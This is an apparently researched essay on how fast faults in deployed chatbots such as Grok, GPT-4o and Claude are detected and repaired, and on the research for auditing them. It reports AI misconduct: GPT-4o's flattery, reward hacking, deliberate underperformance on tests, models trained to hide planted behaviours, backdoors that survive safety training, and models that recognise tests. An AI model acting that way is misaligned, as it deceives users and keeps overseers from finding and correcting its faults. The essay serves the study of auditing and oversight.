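In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used a small set of queries to predict the highest probability that any query in a large set would elicit instructions for making the substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores gave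 forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

Another of their experiments is closer to Grok's case, because it varied the system prompt. They generated 100,000 prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved, for example, seeking power or resisting shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of a bad answer under any prompt, and were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

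Jones and colleagues forecast across at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test questions to a single week of @grok's replies would exceed that. They also assume that the test questions come from the same population as the real ones, but on 8 July users were inventing new ways to provoke the bot. A forecast made with one system prompt might not hold after someone edits the prompt. The tester must also specify the unwanted behaviour in advance, so that software can check for it. A test for dangerous chemistry would not have revealed that Grok would bring up South African farms in replies about baseball.

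Estimating very small probabilities by brute force takes many samples, but Angell and colleagues have found a method that needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many in their tests. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful replies become much more common, then correct for the alteration. If a particular harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model, it counts as only a thousandth of a reply. With 50 such replies in 500 attempts, the estimate for the original model would be 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using direct estimates of this kind as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

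Making the altered model requires access to the weights, so xAI could use this method on Grok but outsiders could not. An estimate for one question also may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### Testing for a changed prompt

Outsiders can run the second method because it needs only a model's replies. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) adapted other researchers' test for whether somebody had copied a secret system prompt. An auditor asks the chatbot five open questions several times each, saves the answers as a baseline, and repeats the process later. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each batch, and calculates how similar the two averages are.

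The batches will differ somewhat even if nothing has changed. To estimate how much they would differ by chance, the software mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them randomly into two groups and compares the groups. It repeats this many times. If the groups differ as much as the real batches in fewer than 5% of the random splits, the test reports a change.

Kröger and Barkett first added religious beliefs to short system prompts. They then used prompts that made the model believe a conspiracy theory but told it not to mention the theory, and asked it general political questions. Across three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the test correctly judged 95% to 100% of the pairs, including those with an unchanged prompt. It also made no mistakes in 50 comparisons using Grok 4's long published prompt. However, the 37 comparisons with a changed prompt all used the same altered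 version, which added conservative Christian values at several points, so they show little about subtler edits.

The "neutral" version of the Grok prompt in the test included the line about politically incorrect claims that many people had blamed for the Hitler posts. This did not affect the result, because the test measures only whether two batches differ, not whether either prompt is acceptable.

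Kröger and Barkett could not test the prompt behind the "white genocide" replies because xAI never published it. But if an auditor had been asking @grok five questions every hour, the test would probably have detected the change well before Toler's post. The replies about South Africa were so unrelated to the questions that even a few should have shifted the average.

In July the auditor would have had to use the public account, since the private version of Grok seems to have behaved normally. Five polite questions in a new thread would probably not have produced praise of Hitler. But the revived instructions also called for a blunter and more human tone, and the change in tone alone might have set off the test. Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a prompt can set it off. If it had been set off, the auditor would have known on Monday night that something had changed, but not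 that the change was dangerous.

Such a sensitive test is a nuisance in daily use, because running it hourly with a 5% threshold would raise more than one false alarm a day. Reducing that to one a month would require a threshold of about 0.14%. The test would probably still have detected most real changes in the experiments, since their average *p*-value (the share of random splits at least as dissimilar as the real batches) was zero to three decimal places. But @grok also searches the news, so its answers can change from one day to the next under the same prompt.

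Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to the system prompt. A new model would presumably set off the test too, but so would any harmless difference between the new model and the old one. If a fault is already present when the auditor collects the baseline, both batches contain it and the test cannot detect it.

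## Faults trained into the weights: how they were found, and how long it took

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday the company knew it had a problem. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This behaviour came from training rather than from an instruction, so the fault was in the weights, and it was still found within days.

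### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether people like it. How much each signal counts strongly affects what the model learns.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer wins. If popularity makes up 30% of the total, the scores are:

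honest: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

Flattery now wins by a hair, and training repeats that small push over a great many answers.

In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

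OpenAI had tested the update before release, and the results were mostly good. None of the tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on that measure.

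Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and they had no figures to counter the good test results. OpenAI launched anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout had begun on Thursday 24 April. OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, then edited the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing other problems. Mitigation took about five days from Thursday, with a partial fix after three. Detection probably took less than three days, but OpenAI gives no date for the first public complaint.

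People found the fault even though their chats were private and OpenAI had not properly announced the changes, which it expected to be subtle. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, and regular users could compare the model with how it had behaved a few days before. But they noticed a sudden increase that weekend, and the older version may well have had a milder form of the same fault, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

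### The goblins

OpenAI also accidentally trained its models into the habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit grew slowly, and the company needed months to explain it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, but says the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

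Without that request, the check might have missed the creatures. A rise of 175% is hard to notice from the outside if the word is rare. If goblins used to appear in one answer in 10,000, they would now appear in about one in 3,600, and each mention would look like a harmless joke. OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming and did not pursue the matter.

With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a much bigger increase, and a second investigation found that most mentions of goblins came from answers using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Those answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions. Per answer, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it.

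The Nerdy personality consisted of a system prompt asking for playful language, so the prompt was an obvious suspect. But OpenAI had also trained its models to play the personality well, using a reward signal that scored how nerdy their answers were. Staff compared answers from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy signal tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

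This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers, but not those elsewhere. OpenAI tracked both during training and found that goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. Behavior learned through reinforcement learning under one condition can spread to others. OpenAI also trains later models on answers written by earlier ones, and many of those used for GPT-5.5 contained goblins or gremlins.

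OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This shows that the fault was not in the Nerdy prompt. An engineer who had only deleted that prompt could easily have concluded that it was, because most mentions of goblins would have disappeared.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. If OpenAI identified the cause of the fault at around the same time, it took far longer than xAI did in any of its incidents, even though anyone could measure this fault by searching for a word.

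Other trained habits may depend on who is asking, which makes them even harder to measure. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with AI systems from six companies. The scripted users differed only in their political identity, which they revealed in small talk before asking about a topic such as abortion. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 still did so for conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. According to Timoneda, a score for Grok's overall bias would not have shown this change.

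Timoneda points out that an outsider usually cannot tell whether the cause is the training or the system prompt, because companies disclose only part of what they do.

### Slow faults outside the weights

Faults outside the weights can also take weeks to trace. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's chatbot Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that run the model, whose weights had not changed.

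One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. At the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second was a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, which put odd characters or broken code into some answers. The third was a hidden error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. When software picks the next token, it usually considers only the most probable ones, and the error disrupted the search for them, so Claude gave lower-quality answers more often.

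Each bug had different symptoms and affected different users, so the complaints did not point to a single cause and at first looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one bug from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic opened the incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after that bug began, and credited detailed user reports with helping to find the causes. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company also admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

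Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had a similar problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three causes, none of them in the weights.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code does before answering, to reduce long waits. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent, but Anthropic reversed the change only after 34 days. On 26 March it introduced a bug in the integration code. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude no longer had a record of why it had done things. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it after 15 days.

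The third cause was a line that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April. It limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, engineers deleted lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed that the new line lowered performance by 3%, and they removed it on 20 April.

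Nobody could have noticed a 3% drop by reading a few answers. If the success rate fell from 70% to 67%, an engineer would have to run about 3,750 tasks with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The fix was as easy as xAI's, since it only required deleting a line, but the fault was much harder to notice than a reply about baseball that brought up South African politics.

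### Training that spreads beyond its subject

Nobody knows which faults in released models have gone unnoticed. Researchers therefore plant faults in models so that they know what there is to find.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer in the training data was code with an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When the researchers asked it harmless questions unrelated to programming, it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi ideology. It gave such answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the more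 capable GPT-4.1.

The insecure code alone does not explain the change. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same code but had the user ask for it, for instance for teaching, the model did not become malicious in the same way. They suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers. Secretly giving users unsafe code is untrustworthy, and the model seems to become untrustworthy in general.

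In another experiment they told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the lists, which often contained numbers such as 666. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers, mostly when the format of the question resembled the training data. Format mattered for the insecure-code models too, and some that had seemed normal with the original questions gave malicious replies when asked to answer in the form of Python code.

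At a rate of 20%, a few dozen questions about topics other than code are enough to find the problem. A developer who checked only whether the training had worked would have found insecure code and nothing else. Betley and colleagues also trained models that were malicious only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. For these models, *s* in the waiting-time formula is close to zero unless users happen to type the trigger.

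These experiments are relevant to Grok's praise of Hitler because GPT-4o started praising Nazi ideology after training that contained no ideology. Training on an unrelated subject could in principle make a model easier to push toward such praise. There is no evidence that this happened at xAI, but searching Grok's training data for extremist text would not be enough to rule it out.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

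Human auditors have had some success at finding planted faults. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams identified the objective without knowing it beforehand. In the same year, Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The auditors could not do so from the models' answers alone.

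*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts both results and points out that people can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. The study replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, were plain in almost any conversation. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, were subtle or appeared only in the right circumstances.

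The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which an AI called PRISM-4 had shown it. When a system prompt identified the second group of models as PRISM-4, they behaved as the documents described. Real news stories about "MechaHitler" also describe how an AI behaves, and a later version of Grok might learn from them in the same way, although its training data would contain much other text about Grok.

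At first the models often disclosed their hidden behaviours when asked about them, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to, again in two ways. The milder method used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger one, KTO, also used the earlier disclosures as examples of what to avoid.

The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write about 25,000 tokens in each investigation and then had to submit ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigation 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

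| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words the tool had supplied | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, a program that tests models in long conversations | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

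The three most successful tools do not need access to the weights. They did better because a second AI model wrote a large and varied set of inputs. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the same techniques gave it no advantage over ordinary chat.

Samples of the user's side of a chat can even reveal what triggers a hidden behaviour. One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found it through ordinary chat, and no tool that read or changed the model's internal activity helped. But when the model had to write what a user might say, it kept producing users who worked at Anthropic, because so many had appeared in its training. The agent then tested how the model treated staff of different companies and found the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with the model trained on documents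 and in 14 of 16 with the one trained on conversations. Both models had also been given the milder training against confessions.

The attempt to make the models more honest did harm, because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. People can make the same mistake, for example with Grok's supposed confessions in May 2025.

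The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs with models trained on documents and with the milder method of teaching them not to confess. It succeeded in 22.2% with models trained on conversations and with the stronger method. For this second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

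More attempts would help a little. If runs were independent, a 22.2% success rate per run would give ten runs a 92% chance of at least one success. The actual chance is probably lower, because a behaviour that one run misses is likely to be missed by the next. Ten runs would also yield 100 guesses, and a real auditor would not know which was right. The agent also had the advantage of knowing that each model had a planted behaviour to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a fault planted by short, narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops more diffusely. But Haiku 4.5 is far from the best model available, and a stronger one would probably do better. When Anthropic had two of its models review the code behind the reasoning bug in Claude Code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

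### Better tools in 2026

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a different way of changing a model's internal activity to make it more honest, an approach that had made results worse in the original test. With this tool, the agent found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench models trained on documents, compared with 42% to 44% without any such tool. These figures don't cover the models trained on conversations, which are harder to audit.

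*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) takes a different approach. The auditor trains the suspect model a little further on a small, fixed set of examples and lets only a limited part of it change. In controlled tests this brought out hidden behaviours even though the auditor did not know the trigger and the examples did not closely match the behaviour. If the method holds up, auditors could avoid the long search for a question that exposes the behaviour. Nobody has yet compared it properly with other auditing methods, and it requires access to the weights or at least permission to train the model.

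*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a way to put a model's internal activity into words. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns some internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a short text, and the second is trained to recover the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. The text therefore has to carry information about the numbers, but training doesn't directly reward it for being true.

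Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. They confirmed such findings with other methods. This matters for audits because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, so a fault may appear only when the model is not being tested. Agents using the method also investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

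Such tools are increasingly needed because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use tools that inspect internal activity.

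The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### Why repair takes longer

OpenAI was able to end GPT-4o's excessive flattery in five days because it could return to the previous version, which was only days out of date. But the goblin habit had grown from one model to the next since at least GPT-5.1, so returning to a version without it would have meant giving up months of other improvements.

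OpenAI instead removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model picked up the habit. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the company added an instruction never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. *Wired* reported on the instruction before OpenAI explained it, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*.

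xAI had used the same kind of stopgap in July 2025 to keep Grok 4 from searching for Musk's views. In OpenAI's case anyone can check that the fault is still there, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with GPT-5.5 and leaves out the lines about goblins.

Filtering the training data may not keep a less visible trait out of a model. The 2026 paper *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become malicious through fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers had it write lists of numbers and removed every list that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining lists could still make another model malicious. A company that trains new models on the output of older ones may pass on a fault in the same way.

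Retraining can also make a fault less visible without removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess to their hidden behaviours, and included examples of those behaviours in the training to preserve them. The models then confessed far less often but still showed the behaviours, so a developer cannot take fewer confessions as a sign that the fault is gone.

An older paper, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), describes an attempt to train a behaviour away. The researchers built models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, and then gave them ordinary safety training. The backdoors persisted. Those models are old by now, but developers still face the same difficulty. If nobody knows the trigger, a model that has lost the behaviour and a model that still has it give the same answers in a test.

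### The cases compared

In the table, obvious faults were found within hours or days, whether they were in a prompt or in the weights. Subtle faults took weeks or months to establish in either place, except for the word limit in Claude Code, which engineers found quickly because they were already investigating complaints about something else. The location of a fault affected its repair more than how quickly it was found. Apart from the planted faults, the table can include only faults that somebody noticed.

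| Case | Location of the fault | Visibility | Detection time | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025 | System prompt, according to xAI | Obvious | About 7 hours at most | Instruction removed, probably within 21 hours |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Integration code, drawing on what the weights had learned | Obvious | Less than 16¼ hours | Text replies off after 16 hours, then instructions deleted |
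| Political slant of Grok's answers, July 2025 | System prompt | Hard to see in one answer | First complaints within 2 days, measurement after about 8 weeks | Repeated changes to the prompt; xAI wanted part of the slant |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | Probably the weights | Obvious to anyone who opened the list of searches | About a day | New lines in the prompt after about 6 days |
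| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Weights | Obvious | Probably less than 3 days | Prompt edit after 3 days, rollback complete after 5 |
| OpenAI's goblins, 2025–26 | Weights | Harmless one at a time | Start unknown; first clear sign in November 2025, cause found months later | Reward removed and data filtered; a line in the prompt for GPT-5.5 |
| Claude's three bugs, August–September 2025 | Servers and compiler | Looked like normal variation | First complaint undated; Anthropic opened an incident after about 4 weeks | Bugs fixed, the longest-lasting after 30 days |
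| Claude Code's lost reasoning, March–April 2026 | Integration code | Only in sessions resumed after an hour | First complaint undated | Bug fixed after 15 days |
| Claude Code's word limit, April 2026 | System prompt | A 3% drop in one test | Found by Anthropic's engineers within 4 days | Line deleted after 4 days |
| Planted behaviours in AuditBench, 2026 | Weights | From obvious to dependent on a trigger | Not timed; found in 22% to 51% of runs, depending on the training | None attempted |

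## Whether quick detection of prompt faults is evidence about faults in the weights

On the evening of 8 July 2025, while xAI was deleting Grok's posts praising Hitler, it said in a statement from the Grok account that "thanks to the millions of users on X" it could quickly identify where the model's training could be improved. CBS News published the full statement.

Users did notice the fault quickly. In its video on the incident, 80,000 Hours describes obscene replies from Grok about Polish politics on Tuesday morning, Central European time. If that means before noon, the replies appeared within four hours of the faulty update, and X users in Poland noticed the change before xAI's staff did. But four days later, xAI said that the underlying model had not caused the posts. If that is correct, xAI had cited how quickly users found bad instructions as a reason to trust its training.

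### The case for fast feedback

Others have argued more carefully that AI companies can find and correct what training gets wrong. Many of them are responding to warnings that compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who had many children, but humans became clever enough to invent contraception. Likewise, a company might train a model to be helpful and get one that pursues something else once it is capable enough. Some people also expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability after which the old safety methods stop working.

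Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities jumped because of a peculiarity of evolution. Evolution could change only genes, so almost everything an animal learned died with it until humans began to pass knowledge on. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution makes one small adjustment per generation. Pope calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers have no such lost learning to recover, and they adjust the network itself at every step.

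Pope thinks AI could still improve very fast, for instance if AI systems take over AI research, but expects that people could experiment along the way. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope goes too far in rejecting all evidence from evolution, since the same standard would rule out most historical comparisons. Even if Pope is right, Pope's essay removes a reason to expect hidden faults but does not measure how quickly developers would notice one.

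Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that to correct a model, developers have to judge its behaviour accurately, choose a correction and carry it out. These steps roughly correspond to detection, attribution and mitigation. Belrose thinks developers are far better placed to carry out corrections than parents or animal trainers, because they can read and change every weight. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates which small change to each weight would most improve the model's score. Belrose calls it "almost impossible to trick". A secret plan to kill people would not help the score, so training would tend to remove it.

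Belrose also quotes the developers' argument for releasing AI gradually. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the only way he knew to solve the problem was "iterating our way through it, learning early", and minimizing the situations in which a company gets only one chance. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that cars and planes became safer this way. They argue that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them.

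The argument is strong because developers see what their models do at enormous scale, hear users' complaints, and can change the weights directly. If abilities grow gradually, developers will also go through many rounds of correction before any model is powerful enough to make a mistake irreversible.

### Faults that nobody sees in time

Wentworth (2022) accepts much of this in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, writing that if people can see the problems and keep correcting them, "we probably survive". Wentworth therefore thinks safety research should concentrate on the cases where that process fails.

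One way to break it is to reward people for hiding problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors and stop the program from reporting the others. Training on human feedback can have a similar effect, because it rewards answers that look good to the person judging them. It corrects the faults that judges notice and favours any that they regularly overlook. This can happen even if the model is not clever and does not intend to deceive anyone.

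People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. It works, and the plans spread around the world before anyone asks whether the generator can be turned into a bomb. The AI would have answered truthfully if asked, but no test of the generator would have prompted anyone to ask.

Other harms take too long to appear in testing. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test could not have revealed its effects on people over decades.

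*Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a story on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of relying on correction. In the story, demons keep human slaves and beat them whenever they try to escape. Because nobody has tried for months, one demon concludes that beatings will keep working as the humans grow stronger than the demons.

Both sides expect people to correct faults they can see. They disagree about how many dangerous faults will be visible, and whether people will see them before the harm is irreversible. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether a developer could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully improve it until it does so everywhere, but calls an attempt to build a superintelligence this way reckless and likely to fail.

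### What each side has made of Grok

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use Grok as evidence for the pessimistic view. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they treat the July posts as proof that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires they want. They cite Musk's complaint that he could not fix the problem in the system prompt because it lay in the foundation model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* makes the same case and adds that developers can only patch local problems by trial and error, with little insight into their causes.

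Both accounts link the posts to the line about "politically incorrect" claims, which is not the line xAI eventually blamed. MIRI's description also doesn't fit July very well, because xAI's engineers traced the posts to three instructions within days. It fits November better, because xAI never explained why Grok praised Musk that month.

Yudkowsky and Soares listed "MechaHitler" as evidence that AI has "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that Hitler and antisemitism are both human, and that most chatbots rarely behave like this. They do not discuss how quickly users found the posts.

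The 80,000 Hours newsletter *If we can't control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?* calls it lucky that xAI could resolve the problem within 16 hours, and warns of later failures that nobody can quickly patch. It attributes the fix to an earlier version of Grok, but the posts ended after 16 hours because xAI switched off text replies. In the video, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to addressing what Grok's visible failures imply about hidden ones. He says that "we are playing on easy mode today", because AI systems misbehave in ways everyone can see rather than subtly sabotaging technical systems that people rely on.

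### What a list of known faults leaves out

The speed at which users find known faults doesn't show how many others exist, because the known faults are the ones people are good at finding. Users could find ten obvious faults in each of two companies' models within a day, even if one company's models had no other faults and the other's had 90 that nobody had noticed. Both companies could truthfully announce that users found every known fault within a day.

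Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could estimate the total number of faults from two independent searches. Suppose users find 20 faults, auditors find 10, and 5 are on both lists. The auditors found a quarter of the users' faults, so they presumably found about a quarter of all faults. That gives a total of about 40, of which about 15 are still unknown.

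But this calculation assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. If the models had another 100 faults that neither group could recognise, the two lists and the estimate of 40 would not change.

Barnett and colleagues run into this problem when they write that millions of people use AI every day and "we rarely, if ever, catch such AIs plotting to kill everyone". How strong that evidence is depends on how likely we are to catch one. They have a good answer to people who treat the mere possibility of a plot as evidence. Homemade cookies from a colleague might be poisoned, but nobody should believe they are without a specific reason. Similarly, the fact that selection hides faults is no reason to think they exist. But there are specific reasons to suspect ordinary quiet faults, such as OpenAI's goblins, which spread through several models before anyone found the cause.

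### A numerical example

Suppose a fault in the weights is hard to see, and two people disagree about how likely anyone is to find it within three months. The optimist puts the chance at 80%, and the pessimist puts it at 20%. A third person has no idea which is right and gives each view a probability of 50%.

Now an obvious prompt fault appears on X, and users report it within a day. The optimist would have given this a chance of 98%. The pessimist would have said 95%, because anybody can see that a bot should not discuss South African farms under a picture of a puppy. By Bayes' rule, the third person's new probability for the optimistic view is:

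(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.508

The incident raises the probability from 50% to 50.8%. Ten independent incidents of this kind would raise it to about 58%, but incidents on the same account with the same users are not independent.

A quiet fault that a researcher planted in a model's weights would be a much better test. If somebody found it within three months, the probability of the optimistic view would rise from 50% to 80%. If nobody did, the probability would fall to 20%. It would take about 45 obvious prompt faults to produce the same rise.

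The result depends on the pessimist's 95%. If that figure were 70%, one incident would raise the probability to 58%. But 95% is fairer, because Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on people missing obvious problems. Someone who doubted that users would report even obvious problems should learn more from the Grok incidents.

Slow detection would have been more informative. If Grok had brought up South Africa for a month without anyone complaining, that would have had a 2% chance under the optimistic view and a 5% chance under the pessimistic one, and the probability of the optimistic view would have dropped to about 29%. The quick detection by xAI's users in May and July is weaker evidence because it was likely under both views.

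The same reasoning limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can conclude from "MechaHitler". If xAI's explanation is right, the company told Grok to match the tone of a thread, and Grok did so when people were praising Hitler. A model with "alien drives" might do that, but so might one that had simply learned to follow instructions and imitate people.

### Location or visibility

In the known cases, a fault's visibility predicts its detection time much better than its location does. People noticed every obvious fault within about four days, whether in a prompt or in the weights, while nearly every subtle one took weeks or months to establish.

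Goedecke, a software blogger, compares Grok's Nazi posts with GPT-4o's flattery and says both models went too far in a direction their makers wanted. OpenAI wanted its model to make users feel good, and Musk wanted his to be more right-wing. xAI says Grok's fault was in the prompt, whereas GPT-4o's was in the weights, but both were extreme enough for ordinary users to notice.

A fault in the weights may have partly caused the July incident. 80,000 Hours reports "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly started using a new reasoning model on X that weekend, before it announced Grok 4. If so, the weights had changed shortly before Grok praised Hitler, whatever the instructions contributed. That would weaken any comparison between faults in the prompt and faults in the weights, but the posts would be just as easy to notice regardless of the cause.

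This reasoning is partly circular, because people tend to call a fault obvious after somebody has found it quickly. In a fairer test, people who know nothing about the cases would read samples of faulty replies and judge how noticeable each fault is. The AuditBench experiments partly avoid the problem, because the researchers knew which faults they had planted before the search began. All of those faults were in the weights, yet some were much easier to see than others.

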